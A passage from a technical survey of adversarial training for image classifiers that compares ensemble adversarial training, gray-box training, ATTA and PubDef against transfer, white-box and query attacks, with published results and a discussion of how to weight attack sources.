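A classifier could learn to handle the frozen models' examples and still fail on examples from other attacks. Tramèr and colleagues address this with a result from domain adaptation, the study of models trained on data from some sources and used on data from another. Here the training sources are the attacks computed on the frozen models, and the new source is a future attacker. With high probability, the classifier's average loss on the future attacker's examples exceeds its average training loss by at most the sum of a term that shrinks as the training set grows and the discrepancy, which measures how much the future attack differs from the training attacks.

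Any two models of the kind being trained give the same label on some fraction of the examples from a training attack, and on some fraction of those from the future attack. The discrepancy is the largest difference between these two fractions that any pair of models can produce, averaged over the training attacks. It is small if models that do well against the training attacks also do well against the future attack. Tramèr and colleagues summarise the condition by saying that the future attacker must not be "much stronger", on average, than those seen in training.

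The bound does not depend on the type of perturbation, so in principle it also covers attacks outside the ε limit. But it uses the largest difference over all pairs of models, and a family of deep networks is flexible enough to contain pairs that agree on one attack and disagree on another, so the bound may be too loose to guarantee anything. Tramèr and colleagues do not calculate the bound for ImageNet and rely on experiments instead.

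### Results on ImageNet

They trained two versions of Inception v3. The first used an ordinary Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet as frozen models, and the second added Inception ResNet v2. The transfer attacks came from three held-out surrogates: Inception v4 and two other ResNets. Five attack methods, applied to each surrogate and to all three together, gave twenty transfer attacks, and the last column gives the error rate under the most damaging one. The attacks used ε = 16/256. All figures are error rates in per cent and include images that the network mislabels without an attack.

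| Training of Inception v3 | Clean | One step, white-box | Worst transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| One-step, own examples only | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| With two frozen models | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| With three frozen models | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |

Adding two frozen models lowers the worst transfer error by 6.8 points and raises the clean error by 1.6. Adding a third lowers the transfer error by only another 0.6 points, which could be chance on 10,000 images, while the white-box error rises by 13.3.

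Tramèr and colleagues attribute that rise to the smaller share of white-box examples, which falls from a third of the adversarial examples to a quarter. They conclude that the main benefit comes from computing examples on models that the training cannot affect, and that a greater variety of models adds little. A defender who adds surrogates while choosing among all sources equally also reduces the share of white-box examples. PubDef, a later defence, uses no white-box examples.

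Part of the rise may instead have occurred because the gradients had become more informative, which makes a one-step white-box attack more effective even if the network is no easier to fool by other means. The one-step attack reached only 7% of an iterative attack's loss on the one-step-trained network, but 13% when training used two frozen models and 18% when it used three, nearly as much as on the undefended network. Two gradient steps also did more damage than a random step followed by one gradient step, the reverse of the result on the one-step-trained network. The experiment changed the white-box share and the set of frozen models together, so it cannot separate these explanations.

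A larger network, Inception ResNet v2, improved more. With two frozen models, its worst transfer error fell from 34.5% to 27.0%, while its clean error rose by 0.4 points. Results on handwritten digits were less consistent. One small convolutional network's worst transfer error fell from 29.3% to 17.2% with one frozen model and to 14.5% with three. For a fully connected network, it rose from 32.5% to 38.6% with one frozen model but fell to 29.8% with three.

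The transfer attacks in these tests were not very demanding. Inception v4 and the two ResNets resemble the models used in training, and all three were undefended. The one-step FGSM attacks transferred best, so the tests included none of the more transferable iterative attacks developed since.

### Iterative attacks and a stronger surrogate

Ensemble adversarial training does not protect against an iterative white-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that iterative attacks, and attacks that take a random step before a gradient step, produced error rates similar to those of the one-step-trained network. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) reported that the ensemble-trained Inception v3 had 1.3% accuracy under the worst of their white-box attacks, little better than an undefended network. If the classifier returns confidence scores, an attacker who doesn't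 know the weights can still estimate its gradients from repeated queries and then use the random-step attack.

Kannan and colleagues also found a transfer attack that violated the bound's condition. They trained a surrogate on iterative attacks, with a penalty for differences between its raw outputs for a clean image and its adversarial version, then used it to compute iterative adversarial examples. These examples reduced the ensemble-trained network's accuracy to 47.1%, from 66.6% under the twenty earlier transfer attacks. Its error of 52.9% was slightly higher than the undefended network's error under those earlier attacks. They suggested that the attack was strong because its surrogate had trained on attacks with several steps, whereas the earlier surrogates had used at most one or two.

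Examples transferred from the surrogate took almost twenty points off the accuracy of the ensemble-trained network, even though the method used to train the surrogate had failed as a defence. Kannan and colleagues had reported 27.9% white-box accuracy for the surrogate, but Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, used a targeted attack to reduce the accuracy of a network trained by the same method to 0.6%.

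### The NIPS 2017 competition

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest held with the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference, which tested ensemble adversarial training against attacks that other teams had written. Teams submitted programs, and the organisers at Google Brain ran every attack against every defence. The final round had 156 attacks, 107 defences and 5,000 secret images, with ε drawn from four values between 4/255 and 16/255. A defence's score was its average accuracy over all attacks, and the organisers later calculated its accuracy under the worst attack.

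The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 entries in the first development round, with 95.3%. Its developers then released the weights, and it served as a baseline in the final round:

| Defence in the final round | Rank | Average accuracy (%) | Accuracy under worst attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned denoiser in front of four networks | 1 | 95.3 | 11.8 |
| Random resizing and padding, then the released network | 2 | 92.4 | 25.2 |
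| Random changes to the image, then the released network | 24 | 87.2 | 53.6 |
| The released network alone | 56 | 77.3 | 1.9 |

The attacks had improved between the two rounds, and attackers could now compute gradients on the released network. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) describes the winning untargeted attack, which ran ten steps with momentum on eight models at once. Three were ensemble-trained networks that Tramèr and colleagues had released, including the baseline. The baseline's worst-case accuracy of 1.9% is therefore nearly a white-box result, and it is close to the 1.3% that Kannan and colleagues measured on Inception v3.

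An average over submitted attacks can hide such a failure. If a real attacker can try several methods and keep the best, the last column matters more for a safety-critical classifier. By that measure, the winner did much worse than the entry in 24th place. That entry's 53.6% is impressive because it held even against attacks aimed directly at the released weights. However, the attackers didn't know which classifiers they would face, so the result is little evidence of how the entry would do against an adaptive attack that accounts for the random changes, for example by averaging gradients over many of them.

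The winning defence also used transferred examples. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) trained a network to remove perturbations produced by 14 kinds of attack, most of them iterative attacks on several models at once. It placed a denoiser in front of each of four classifiers, two of them ensemble-trained, and averaged their outputs. Newer attacks defeat this type of defence much more often. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a basic attack on four ordinary networks at once fooled the denoiser defence on 63.0% of images, compared with 43.4% for an adversarially trained network.

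### Using earlier stages of the same training run

Ensemble adversarial training requires several trained models before the main training can begin. Two later methods instead draw on the training run itself. Gray-box adversarial training saves old versions of the network and computes new examples on them, while ATTA saves the perturbations and keeps improving them on the current network.

Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, save a copy of the network each time the training loss has dropped by another 0.2, and stop saving once the loss is below 0.5. Each batch then contains clean images, FGSM examples computed on the current network and FGSM examples computed on one saved copy. They rotate through the copies, using each for a quarter of a pass through the data. Saving by the drop in loss instead of at fixed intervals avoids collecting many nearly identical copies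 late in training, when the network changes slowly.

The idea came from a weakness in networks trained on one-step adversarial examples. The finished network resisted FGSM examples computed on itself but did badly on those computed on its own early versions. Worst-case accuracy is therefore the lowest accuracy under FGSM examples computed on the network at any stage of training. The table gives this figure in per cent and, for ensemble training, shows the range over three choices of frozen models. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories.

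| Training | CIFAR-100, ε = 8/255 | CIFAR-100, ε = 16/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 44.0 | 18.6 | 56.1 | 22.9 |
| Ensemble | 35.7–37.4 | 14.3–16.0 | 54.0–56.1 | 31.0–34.8 |
| Gray-box | 65.4 | 67.4 | 79.3 | 60.8 |

These gains are probably much larger than the real improvement in robustness. On CIFAR-100, the gray-box network is more accurate at 16/255 than at 8/255. An attacker with the larger budget can do everything that one with the smaller budget can, so a competent attack could not produce this result, which is a typical sign of label leaking or gradient masking. The CIFAR-10 figure of 79.3% at 8/255 is also suspicious, since it came from a small ResNet-18 and is higher than the record robust accuracy of 2024. The experiment does show that saved copies help a network resist one-step attacks generated from its earlier versions,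 with little overhead, but it does not establish robustness to iterative attacks.

Adversarial training with transferable adversarial examples (ATTA) aims to reduce the computation that iterative attacks require. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) observed in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* that a network changes little from one pass through the data to the next, so a perturbation that works now will probably work in the next pass. They tested adversarial examples from each of the three preceding passes on the current network. The examples kept more than 93% of their effect, measured either by errors or by loss, and transferred better than examples from separately trained copies.

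ATTA stores the perturbation for each image and uses it as the starting point in the next pass, keeping the perturbed image within ε of the original. Taking one attack step per pass can then be as effective as running a multi-step attack from scratch. On CIFAR-10, single steps accumulated over ten passes raised the loss as much as a new 12-step attack.

Random cropping and flipping make stored perturbations harder to reuse, because a perturbation no longer lines up with the image after a different crop or flip. ATTA reverses the crop or flip before storing the perturbation. Without this correction, robust accuracy fell from 51.0% to 42.6%. ATTA also discards all perturbations every ten passes on CIFAR-10, because the weights change quickly early in training and perturbations from that period soon become useless.

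Zheng and colleagues compared ATTA with ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031:

| Training | Attack steps per pass | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under 20-step PGD (%) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1 | 93.2 | 22.3 | 435 |
| PGD | 10 | 87.5 | 47.1 | 2,027 |
| ATTA | 1 | 85.7 | 51.0 | 134 |
| ATTA | 10 | 83.8 | 54.3 | 690 |

One-step ATTA is slightly more robust than ten-step PGD training and takes a fifteenth of the time. Only part of that saving comes from reusing perturbations. Ten-step ATTA takes as many attack steps per pass as ten-step PGD training but finishes in about a third of the time, so roughly a threefold saving must come from something else, most likely a shorter schedule, since ATTA trained for 40 passes while the PGD networks used their own authors' settings. That still leaves a fivefold saving. With the TRADES loss, one-step ATTA reached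 54.5% in 199 minutes, compared with 56.6% in 2,028 minutes for the ordinary ten-step version.

ATTA's robustness figures are more credible than those for gray-box training because they come from iterative attacks. The ten-step ATTA network had 52.6% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD. But ATTA's final attack step always uses the gradients of the network being trained, which the network can still distort, so ATTA lacks the main advantage of ensemble adversarial training. It is best understood as a way to do iterative white-box training with less computation.

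### Combining transferred examples with iterative training

If iterative white-box training worked perfectly, transferred examples within the same budget would add nothing, since PGD would already have found perturbations at least as harmful. This is roughly the case on CIFAR-10, where examples transferred from an independent copy of the network did less damage to the PGD-trained network than white-box PGD did.

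On ImageNet at a budget of 16/255, Kannan and colleagues used iterative training on Inception v3, with equal parts clean and PGD examples. The network got 3.9% accuracy under white-box attack and 36.5% under transfer attack, while the ensemble-trained network got 1.3% under white-box attack and 47.1% under transfer attack. Transferred examples may therefore be most useful where the budget is too large, or the network too small, for iterative training to succeed. The comparison did not include a network trained with both methods, so it does not show whether combining them would give both advantages.

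*Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared adversarial examples from many adversarially trained and ordinary models. Those from adversarially trained models transferred better, most of all to targets that were also adversarially trained. The paper attributes this to such models relying on more meaningful features, which different networks share, so perturbing those features affects many networks at once. The result fits what Kannan and colleagues found in 2018 and shows a gap in the original recipe, which used only undefended frozen models. Including examples from at least one adversarially trained surrogate should bring the training mixture closer to the attacks that an adversarially trained classifier will face.

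The defender does not need to look for the most robust surrogate. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and used models from different parts of the ranking as surrogates for nine attacks. A surrogate's robustness had no consistent relation to how well the attacks transferred, with correlations between −0.5 and 0.5 depending on the attack. This is compatible with the other 2025 result, which compares defended models with ordinary ones rather than with each other.

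Mixing several attacks may also help, because a classifier can learn to recognise one attack without resisting others. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) tested this on five detectors of manipulated images. After the detectors were trained on PGD examples, PGD fooled none of them more than 0.3% of the time, but FGSM still fooled them 7% to 43% of the time. FGSM is normally the weaker attack, so the detectors had probably learned to recognise traces that PGD leaves in an image. PGD fooled detectors trained on FGSM examples 8% to 72% of the time.

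The same benchmark then trained the detectors on examples from several attacks and surrogates together. Attack success rates became low for most combinations of detector and attack, but two of the five detectors each remained more vulnerable to one of the attacks. The paper takes this as a sign that examples from too many surrogates and attacks can harm training. The evidence is limited, but it is consistent with the ImageNet table, where adding a third frozen model gave almost no further protection against transferred examples.

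## Training only on transferred examples

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) trains a classifier on clean data and on static adversarial examples computed on a few public models. It uses no white-box examples because its designers do not expect a white-box attacker. Ensemble adversarial training, by contrast, used transferred examples to repair a flaw in one-step white-box training. PubDef's clean accuracy stays close to that of an undefended network.

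### The attacker PubDef assumes

The threat model is transfer attack with public models (TAPM). The attacker can download every public model for the task and compute gradients on it, but cannot train or fine-tune a network, perhaps because no suitable training data is public or because training would cost more than the attack would earn. The attacker can send altered inputs to the target, but not the long series of trial inputs that a query attack needs. The defender knows the same public models.

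*Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models* (2023), a shorter summary by Sitawarin and colleagues, describes this attacker as "weaker" than the usual transfer attacker, who can train surrogates freely. They arrived at the threat model by elimination. An operator can prevent white-box attacks by keeping the weights secret, and can hinder query attacks by returning only labels, limiting the rate of requests and monitoring them for suspicious patterns. None of this stops someone who prepares an input on a public model and sends it once. That attack also takes the fewest resources, so they expect it to become the most common.

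### A game with four source models

The attacker in this threat model chooses from a finite list of pairs, each made up of one source model (the surrogate) and one attack method. Sitawarin and colleagues treat this as a zero-sum game in which the defender's payoff is accuracy on the attacked inputs. They work through a small case with four public models and PGD as the only attack.

In the first version of the game, the defender trains four classifiers, each on examples from one source model, and chooses among them at random. Each classifier is accurate on examples from its own source model and less accurate on examples from the others. If both sides choose their probabilities optimally, the expected accuracy is 73.0%.

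In the second version, the defender trains a single classifier on all four attacks:

min over θ of E [ L(f(x), y) + Σᵢ πᵢ · L(f(xᵢ), y) ]

Here xᵢ is the adversarial example from the i-th pair of source model and attack, and πᵢ is its weight. Unlike the examples in PGD training, xᵢ does not depend on the weights θ of the classifier being trained. With equal πᵢ, the classifier's accuracy against the four attacks was 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0%. Even against the attacker's best choice, its accuracy is 17 points above that of the first version, because one network can learn to resist all four attacks and the defender no longer has to guess which one the attacker will use.

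Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees an optimal strategy in the first game but does not apply to the second, which has no known efficient solution. Equal weighting is therefore a heuristic, and other weights might do better.

### Choosing the source models

Training on examples from every public model would take too much computation. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the way a source model was trained mattered more than its architecture, so they sort public models into four groups: ordinary training, adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget, adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget, and training to withstand corruptions such as noise and blur. They take any model from the first group and the most robust public model from each of the other three. They then test against transfer attacks from all the public models, and replace a source if attacks from another model in its group do more damage.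 They replaced one source each for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and none for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet have only three groups because public models with ℓ2 training were hard to find.

They tested the grouping on CIFAR-10 by leaving out one source at a time. The last column gives accuracy under the most damaging transfer attack.

| Source models used in training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under worst transfer (%) |
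|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| Without the ordinary model | 95.4 | 83.4 |
| Without the ℓ∞ model | 95.3 | 80.6 |
| Without the ℓ2 model | 95.0 | 60.1 |
| Without the corruption model | 94.9 | 56.9 |

In every case, the most damaging attack came from the missing group. A classifier trained on a single ℓ2 source had over 80% accuracy against attacks from the ℓ∞ group, but training on an ℓ∞ source gave little protection against the ℓ2 group.

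Once each group is represented, more models add little. Training on all 24 public models raised accuracy under attack by about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about as much. The choice within a group matters more, since a random model from each group gave only 77.3% on average. This need not conflict with the 2025 finding that a surrogate's robustness has no consistent relation to how well its attacks transfer, because a good model to attack from is not necessarily a good one to train against.

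The defender also has to set the weights πᵢ. Sitawarin and colleagues tried weighting all sources equally, drawing one at random for each training step, using only the one or two that currently do the most damage, and adjusting the weights to follow each source's recent loss or accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the results ranged from 86.1% to 88.9%, with random drawing giving the 88.6% in the table. On ImageNet they ranged from 57.3% to 63.0%. The paper's introduction reports 62.3% for ImageNet, from equal weights, while its main results table reports 63.0%, from weights that follow the loss.

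PubDef saves computation because the defender generates the adversarial examples only once. If T is the time for one pass through the data with ten-step white-box training, generating the examples takes 16T with four source models, four versions of each image and ten PGD steps. Each training pass then takes 0.2T with random drawing. Fifty passes therefore take 26T in total, compared with 50T for white-box training, and the 200 passes used for CIFAR-10 take 56T, compared with 200T. A defender short of storage can keep one version of each image instead of four, which lowered accuracy under attack by only 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on ImageNet. The other weightings train on several sources at each step, so the best ImageNet networks took longer than 0.2T per pass.

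### Results against 264 transfer attacks

The main test used 264 transfer attacks, one for each combination of 24 public source models (half ordinary, half robust) and 11 attack algorithms. The table compares PubDef with an undefended network and with the best white-box-trained network of the same architecture on RobustBench. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under the most damaging of the 264 attacks, in per cent.

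| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.3 / 0.0 | 81.5 / 0.0 | 80.4 / 0.0 |
| Best white-box training | 85.3 / 68.8 | 68.8 / 32.8 | 63.0 / 36.2 |
| PubDef | 96.1 / 88.6 | 76.2 / 50.8 | 78.6 / 63.0 |

PubDef does better on both measures on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 it loses 0.2 points of clean accuracy, compared with 11 for white-box training. It also beats two defences that train several networks together to be dissimilar, which reached 59.6% and 66.7% on CIFAR-10 even with white-box adversarial training added.

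PubDef's advantage on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet may be smaller than it looks, because the white-box-trained networks it was compared with also seem to be among the 24 source models. Unless Sitawarin and colleagues excluded attacks generated on the same network they were testing, one of the "transfer" attacks on each of these networks was really a white-box attack, whereas PubDef's weights stayed secret. The CIFAR-10 comparison does not have this problem, and PubDef still leads there by 20 points.

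The worst-case figure also applies only to an attacker who uses the same source model and algorithm for every image. An attacker who can try several combinations on each image would do at least as well, and probably better.

PubDef trained on three or four of the 264 attacks, depending on the dataset. Its accuracy under the worst of all 264 was lower than its accuracy against the attacks it trained on, by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the test models had also influenced the choice of sources, so they were not fully independent. PubDef generalises well to new models trained in familiar ways, but leaving out either the ℓ2 or the corruption source lowered its accuracy below the 68.8% of white-box training.

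Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that PubDef generalises because transferred perturbations lie in a small part of the space of possible changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, but 264 perturbations can span at most 264 dimensions. On three test images, about 15 directions accounted for 90% of the variation among perturbations from the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 groups. Perturbations from different ordinary models were much less alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.04, so the explanation fits them less well.

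They also computed attacks on ensembles of four public models. The best of these left PubDef with 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so it was weaker than the best attack from a single model. Larger ensembles are a harder test. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) choose four models at random from a pool of 20 at each attack step, which takes no more computation than using the same four throughout. At a budget of 16/255, this raised the success rate of a momentum attack on the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 from 69.1% to 89.6%, counted over images that all the models had labelled correctly. Using all 20 at every step raised it to 95.2%. PubDef was not among the eight main targets, so these results don't show how it would fare against a larger pool.

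A defence may also overfit, resisting mainly attacks similar to those used to optimise it. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found this after testing 23 transfer attacks on 11 defences, including PubDef. Its example is DiffPure, which tries to remove perturbations before classification. DiffPure had beaten adversarial training in its original white-box evaluation, but transfer attacks that changed an image's semantic content fooled it within the same budget. PubDef's training uses only PGD examples with a limit on how much each pixel changes, and Sitawarin and colleagues did not examine other kinds of change, such as a sticker on a sign.

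### White-box and query attacks

PGD with enough steps reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0% if the attacker has its weights. The three-feature intrusion detector shows how a classifier can resist every attack on a list and still fail. At ε = 0.3, it withstood attacks computed separately on two surrogates that each had one wrong gradient sign. If those surrogates were the only public models, the detector's accuracy against attacks from each one would be perfect, but the white-box attack and an attack on the surrogates' average both succeed.

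Query attacks can also find the gaps. The Square attack changes square patches of the image at random and uses the classifier's confidence scores to decide which changes to keep. Sitawarin and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with and without an existing defence that adds random noise to each input:

| Training | Added noise (standard deviation) | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy after 100 queries (%) | Accuracy after 1,000 queries (%) |
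|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | None | 96.3 | 36.6 | 0.2 |
| No adversarial training | 0.02 | 89.2 | 75.4 | 66.2 |
| White-box | None | 85.3 | 77.9 | 67.3 |
| White-box | 0.02 | 85.0 | 81.7 | 78.9 |
| PubDef | None | 96.1 | 55.2 | 8.8 |
| PubDef | 0.02 | 88.9 | 82.1 | 79.8 |

Without noise, 1,000 queries reduce PubDef's accuracy to 8.8%. With noise, its accuracy is 79.8%, slightly higher than that of white-box training with the same noise. But the noise lowers PubDef's clean accuracy by seven points, and its lead over white-box training on clean images shrinks from about eleven points to four. An ordinary network reaches 66.2% with noise alone, so much of the protection comes from the noise. An attacker who knows about the noise could send each trial input several times and average the scores, though this would take more queries.

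Returning only labels makes attacks harder but does not prevent them. After 1,000 queries, one label-only attack needed an average change of 0.047 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, to fool PubDef, compared with 0.028 for an undefended network and 0.154 for a white-box-trained one.

The two kinds of protection may generally conflict. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update in training. Lowering it improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%, while raising it improved robustness to query attacks by up to 28%. They attribute this to a low learning rate making the network less smooth, so that its gradients differ more from a surrogate's but a small, well-chosen change can fool it more easily.

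Zimmer and Karame's experiments are stronger evidence than their theoretical bound, which does not settle the matter. Greater curvature in the target raises the bound directly, and the total falls only if the gradients of the two models become dissimilar enough to compensate. Demontis and colleagues had also found that targets with smaller gradients are harder to fool with examples from any surrogate. PubDef has the strengths and weaknesses that Zimmer and Karame predict for a less smooth network, though only measuring its curvature could show whether that is the reason. The conflict between robustness to white-box attacks and robustness to transferred attacks is not absolute, since they also found training settings that improved both, most effectively when several separately trained models were used together.

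### How much secrecy and query limits can do

Sitawarin and colleagues accept these weaknesses because they expect other security measures to compensate for them. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* likewise concentrates on transfer attacks, on the grounds that secret weights prevent white-box attacks and rate limits largely counter query attacks. This argument is reasonable for a classifier on the operator's own server, where the operator controls the model files and can see every request.

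Keeping the weights secret matters far more than hiding whether the model is defended. The same 2025 paper found that attacks work better when the surrogate and target are both defended or both undefended. Against 66 defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack from undefended surrogates lowered average accuracy by 4.6 points, while the best from a defended surrogate lowered it by 17.2. In a game-theoretic comparison, however, revealing that the target was defended lowered accuracy by at most about one point, and made no difference in 7 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, because the attacker's best strategy was usually to assume a defence anyway. By contrast, revealing PubDef's weights lowers its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.6% to zero.

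Developers often build private classifiers by fine-tuning a public encoder, a network that turns raw inputs into useful features. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) used such encoders to attack private classifiers of EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity in the brain, without querying the classifiers. It concluded that keeping the final weights private does not necessarily prevent these attacks. A defender who fine-tunes a public encoder should probably include it among the sources of transferred examples, because a list of public models for the same task could miss it.

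PubDef's threat model excludes attackers who can train a surrogate. Sitawarin and colleagues concede that a determined and well-funded attacker could assemble a dataset, pay people to label it or use the target's own answers as labels, and then use the resulting private model to attack. The attacker can query the target for labels with unaltered inputs, so a monitor that looks for repeated small changes may not detect the queries. The CIFAR-10 results with a group left out suggest that accuracy could fall to roughly 57% to 60% if the new surrogate is unlike any of the sources. It could fall further if the attacker tunes the surrogate to imitate the target.

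The argument is weakest for devices that leave the operator's control. Sitawarin and colleagues themselves warn that attackers can recover the weights of a model deployed to users, and cite research on Google's phishing-page filter and Tesla's Autopilot. Someone who buys a car or a piece of protective equipment can take it apart and test as many inputs on it as they like, so neither secret weights nor query limits protect the model. What they learn from one unit applies to every other unit with the same weights.

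Attacks built on an extracted classifier may also fool classifiers that were trained separately. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that attacks transfer more strongly between defences whose robust components are sensitive to similar changes. It tested image encoders and programs that clean an input before classification, so extending the result to PubDef is a conjecture. But if several manufacturers trained on examples transferred from the same few public models, a PubDef classifier extracted from one product might be a good surrogate for the others. For equipment that an attacker can buy and take apart, the defender therefore needs white-box examples in training, even if they lower clean accuracy somewhat.

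## Choosing the weights of the mixture

Ensemble adversarial training takes a third or a quarter of its adversarial examples from the classifier itself, and PubDef takes none. Both methods minimise a version of the same objective:

min over θ of E [ c · L(f(x), y) + Σᵢ πᵢ · L(f(xᵢ), y) ]

The first term is the loss on the clean input, with weight c. Each xᵢ is an adversarial version of x from one source, and πᵢ is that source's weight. The πᵢ are nonnegative and add up to 1. In mixed training, x₁ might come from PGD on the current classifier, so it changes with θ, while x₂, x₃ and x₄ are static examples from three surrogates. PubDef sets c = 1 and has no x₁. Ensemble adversarial training with two frozen models also amounts to c = 1, with a weight of 1/3 for each of its three sources.

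### Rules for the weights

A defender can fix the weights in advance or let them change during training. The last column of the table shows the number of pairs of forward and backward passes per batch, for three static sources and one white-box source with ten PGD steps. This number includes one pair for the clean inputs but not the one-off work of generating the static examples.

| Rule | Weights | Pairs of passes per batch |
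|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | πᵢ chosen in advance | 15 |
| Average over sources | πᵢ = 1/4 for every source | 15 |
| One source drawn at random | πᵢ = 1 for the drawn source, 0 for the rest | 4.5 on average |
| Worst source for each input | πᵢ = 1 for the source with the highest loss on that input, 0 for the rest | 12, plus 3 forward passes |
| Weights that follow the damage | πᵢ proportional to the recent loss on source i | 15 |

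Drawing source i with probability πᵢ gives the same update on average as training on all the sources with those weights, but each update is noisier. The defender runs the ten attack steps only after drawing the white-box source, so a batch takes 2 + 10π₁ pairs of forward and backward passes on average, which is 4.5 when all four sources are equally likely.

The worst-source rule replaces the weighted sum with maxᵢ L(f(xᵢ), y). The defender computes all four examples, runs each through the network and trains on the one with the highest loss. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) introduced this rule and the average rule for training against several kinds of perturbation at once.

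The last rule in the table lies between these two. Sitawarin and colleagues tried it for PubDef, keeping a running loss μᵢ for each source:

μᵢ ← (1 − α) · μᵢ + α · L(f(xᵢ), y)

πᵢ = μᵢ / Σⱼ μⱼ

A larger α makes the weights respond faster to recent batches. If the running loss is 1.5 on white-box examples and 0.5 on each of three surrogates' examples, the white-box source gets half the weight. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) instead makes the weights part of the inner maximisation and uses their values during training to show which attacks are hardest to resist.

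The defender can also use such weights as probabilities for drawing one source per batch. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lₚ-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) do this with error rates instead of losses. They update an attack's error rate only on the batches that use that attack, so they don't need to run any attacks beyond those used for training.

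One weakness of following the loss is that the rule may favor a source that no classifier could resist. If some attacked images no longer match their labels, their loss stays high and the rule keeps giving them weight.

### An invented example with two classifiers

Suppose that a defender has trained two classifiers on different mixtures and measured their error rates. All the numbers here are invented.

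| Classifier | White-box error (%) | Transferred error (%) | Equally weighted error (%) | Error on the worst source (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 35 | 60 |
| B | 45 | 30 | 37.5 | 45 |

A has the lower error when the two sources are weighted equally, but B has the lower error when each is judged on its worst source. If the white-box weight is π, A's weighted error is 10 + 50π and B's is 30 + 15π. These are equal at π = 4/7, or about 0.57, and B's error is lower when π is above that.

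The number of sources also affects this choice. If the defender adds two more surrogates with the same transferred error rates and weights all four sources equally, the white-box weight falls from 1/2 to 1/4. A's weighted error is then 22.5% and B's is 33.75%, although neither classifier has changed. To keep the white-box weight constant, the defender has to fix it separately and divide the remaining weight among the surrogates.

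A defender who set the weights in proportion to either classifier's error rates would prefer B. Classifier A's error rates give a white-box weight of 6/7 and B's give 0.6, both above the 4/7 threshold for preferring B.

Tramèr and Boneh's rule aims to reduce the error under the worst attack for each input, which can be higher than the error on the worst source. An attacker who can try both sources on every input fools A on 60% to 70% of inputs and B on 45% to 75%, depending on how much the errors on the two sources overlap. If B's errors never overlapped, B would be the worse classifier by this measure. With equal budgets, however, inputs on which only the transferred example fools the classifier should be rare, and many of them would be a sign of gradient masking.

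### Experiments with several kinds of perturbation

Most experiments on these weighting rules mix white-box attacks with different budgets, such as a small change to every pixel (ℓ∞) and a large change to a few (ℓ1). Their main measure is union accuracy, the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every attack in the set.

Tramèr and Boneh proved that, in a simple artificial task, no classifier can resist certain pairs of perturbation types together. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the correct label (+1 or −1), and many weak features that each carry a little evidence. An ℓ∞ attack can shift all the weak features enough to reverse their combined evidence, but it can't flip the strong one. An ℓ1 attack can flip the strong feature, but its budget is too small to matter when spread over the weak ones. A classifier that relies on either kind of feature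 therefore fails against one of the attacks. No classifier can get its average error over the two attacks below 50%, the error rate from always giving the same answer.

The conflict was milder on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 4/255 for ℓ∞ and 2000/255 for ℓ1. A network trained only on ℓ∞ examples had 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks but only 16.4% union accuracy. The average rule raised union accuracy to 59.4% and the worst-source rule to 61.1%. A network trained only on ℓ1 examples had 66.2% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks, the lower of the two single-attack results, so one network without any trade-off could have reached 66.2% on both.

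Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, pointed out that both rules run each attack separately, so no attack can use the space that the other budgets allow. Their method, multi steepest descent, chooses among the norms at every step of a single attack:

δₚ = Πₚ( δ + vₚ(δ) ) for each norm p

δ ← the δₚ with the highest loss

Here vₚ is the step that raises the loss fastest under norm p, and Πₚ pulls the result back within that norm's budget. All the candidate steps use the same gradient, so each attack step needs only one backward pass.

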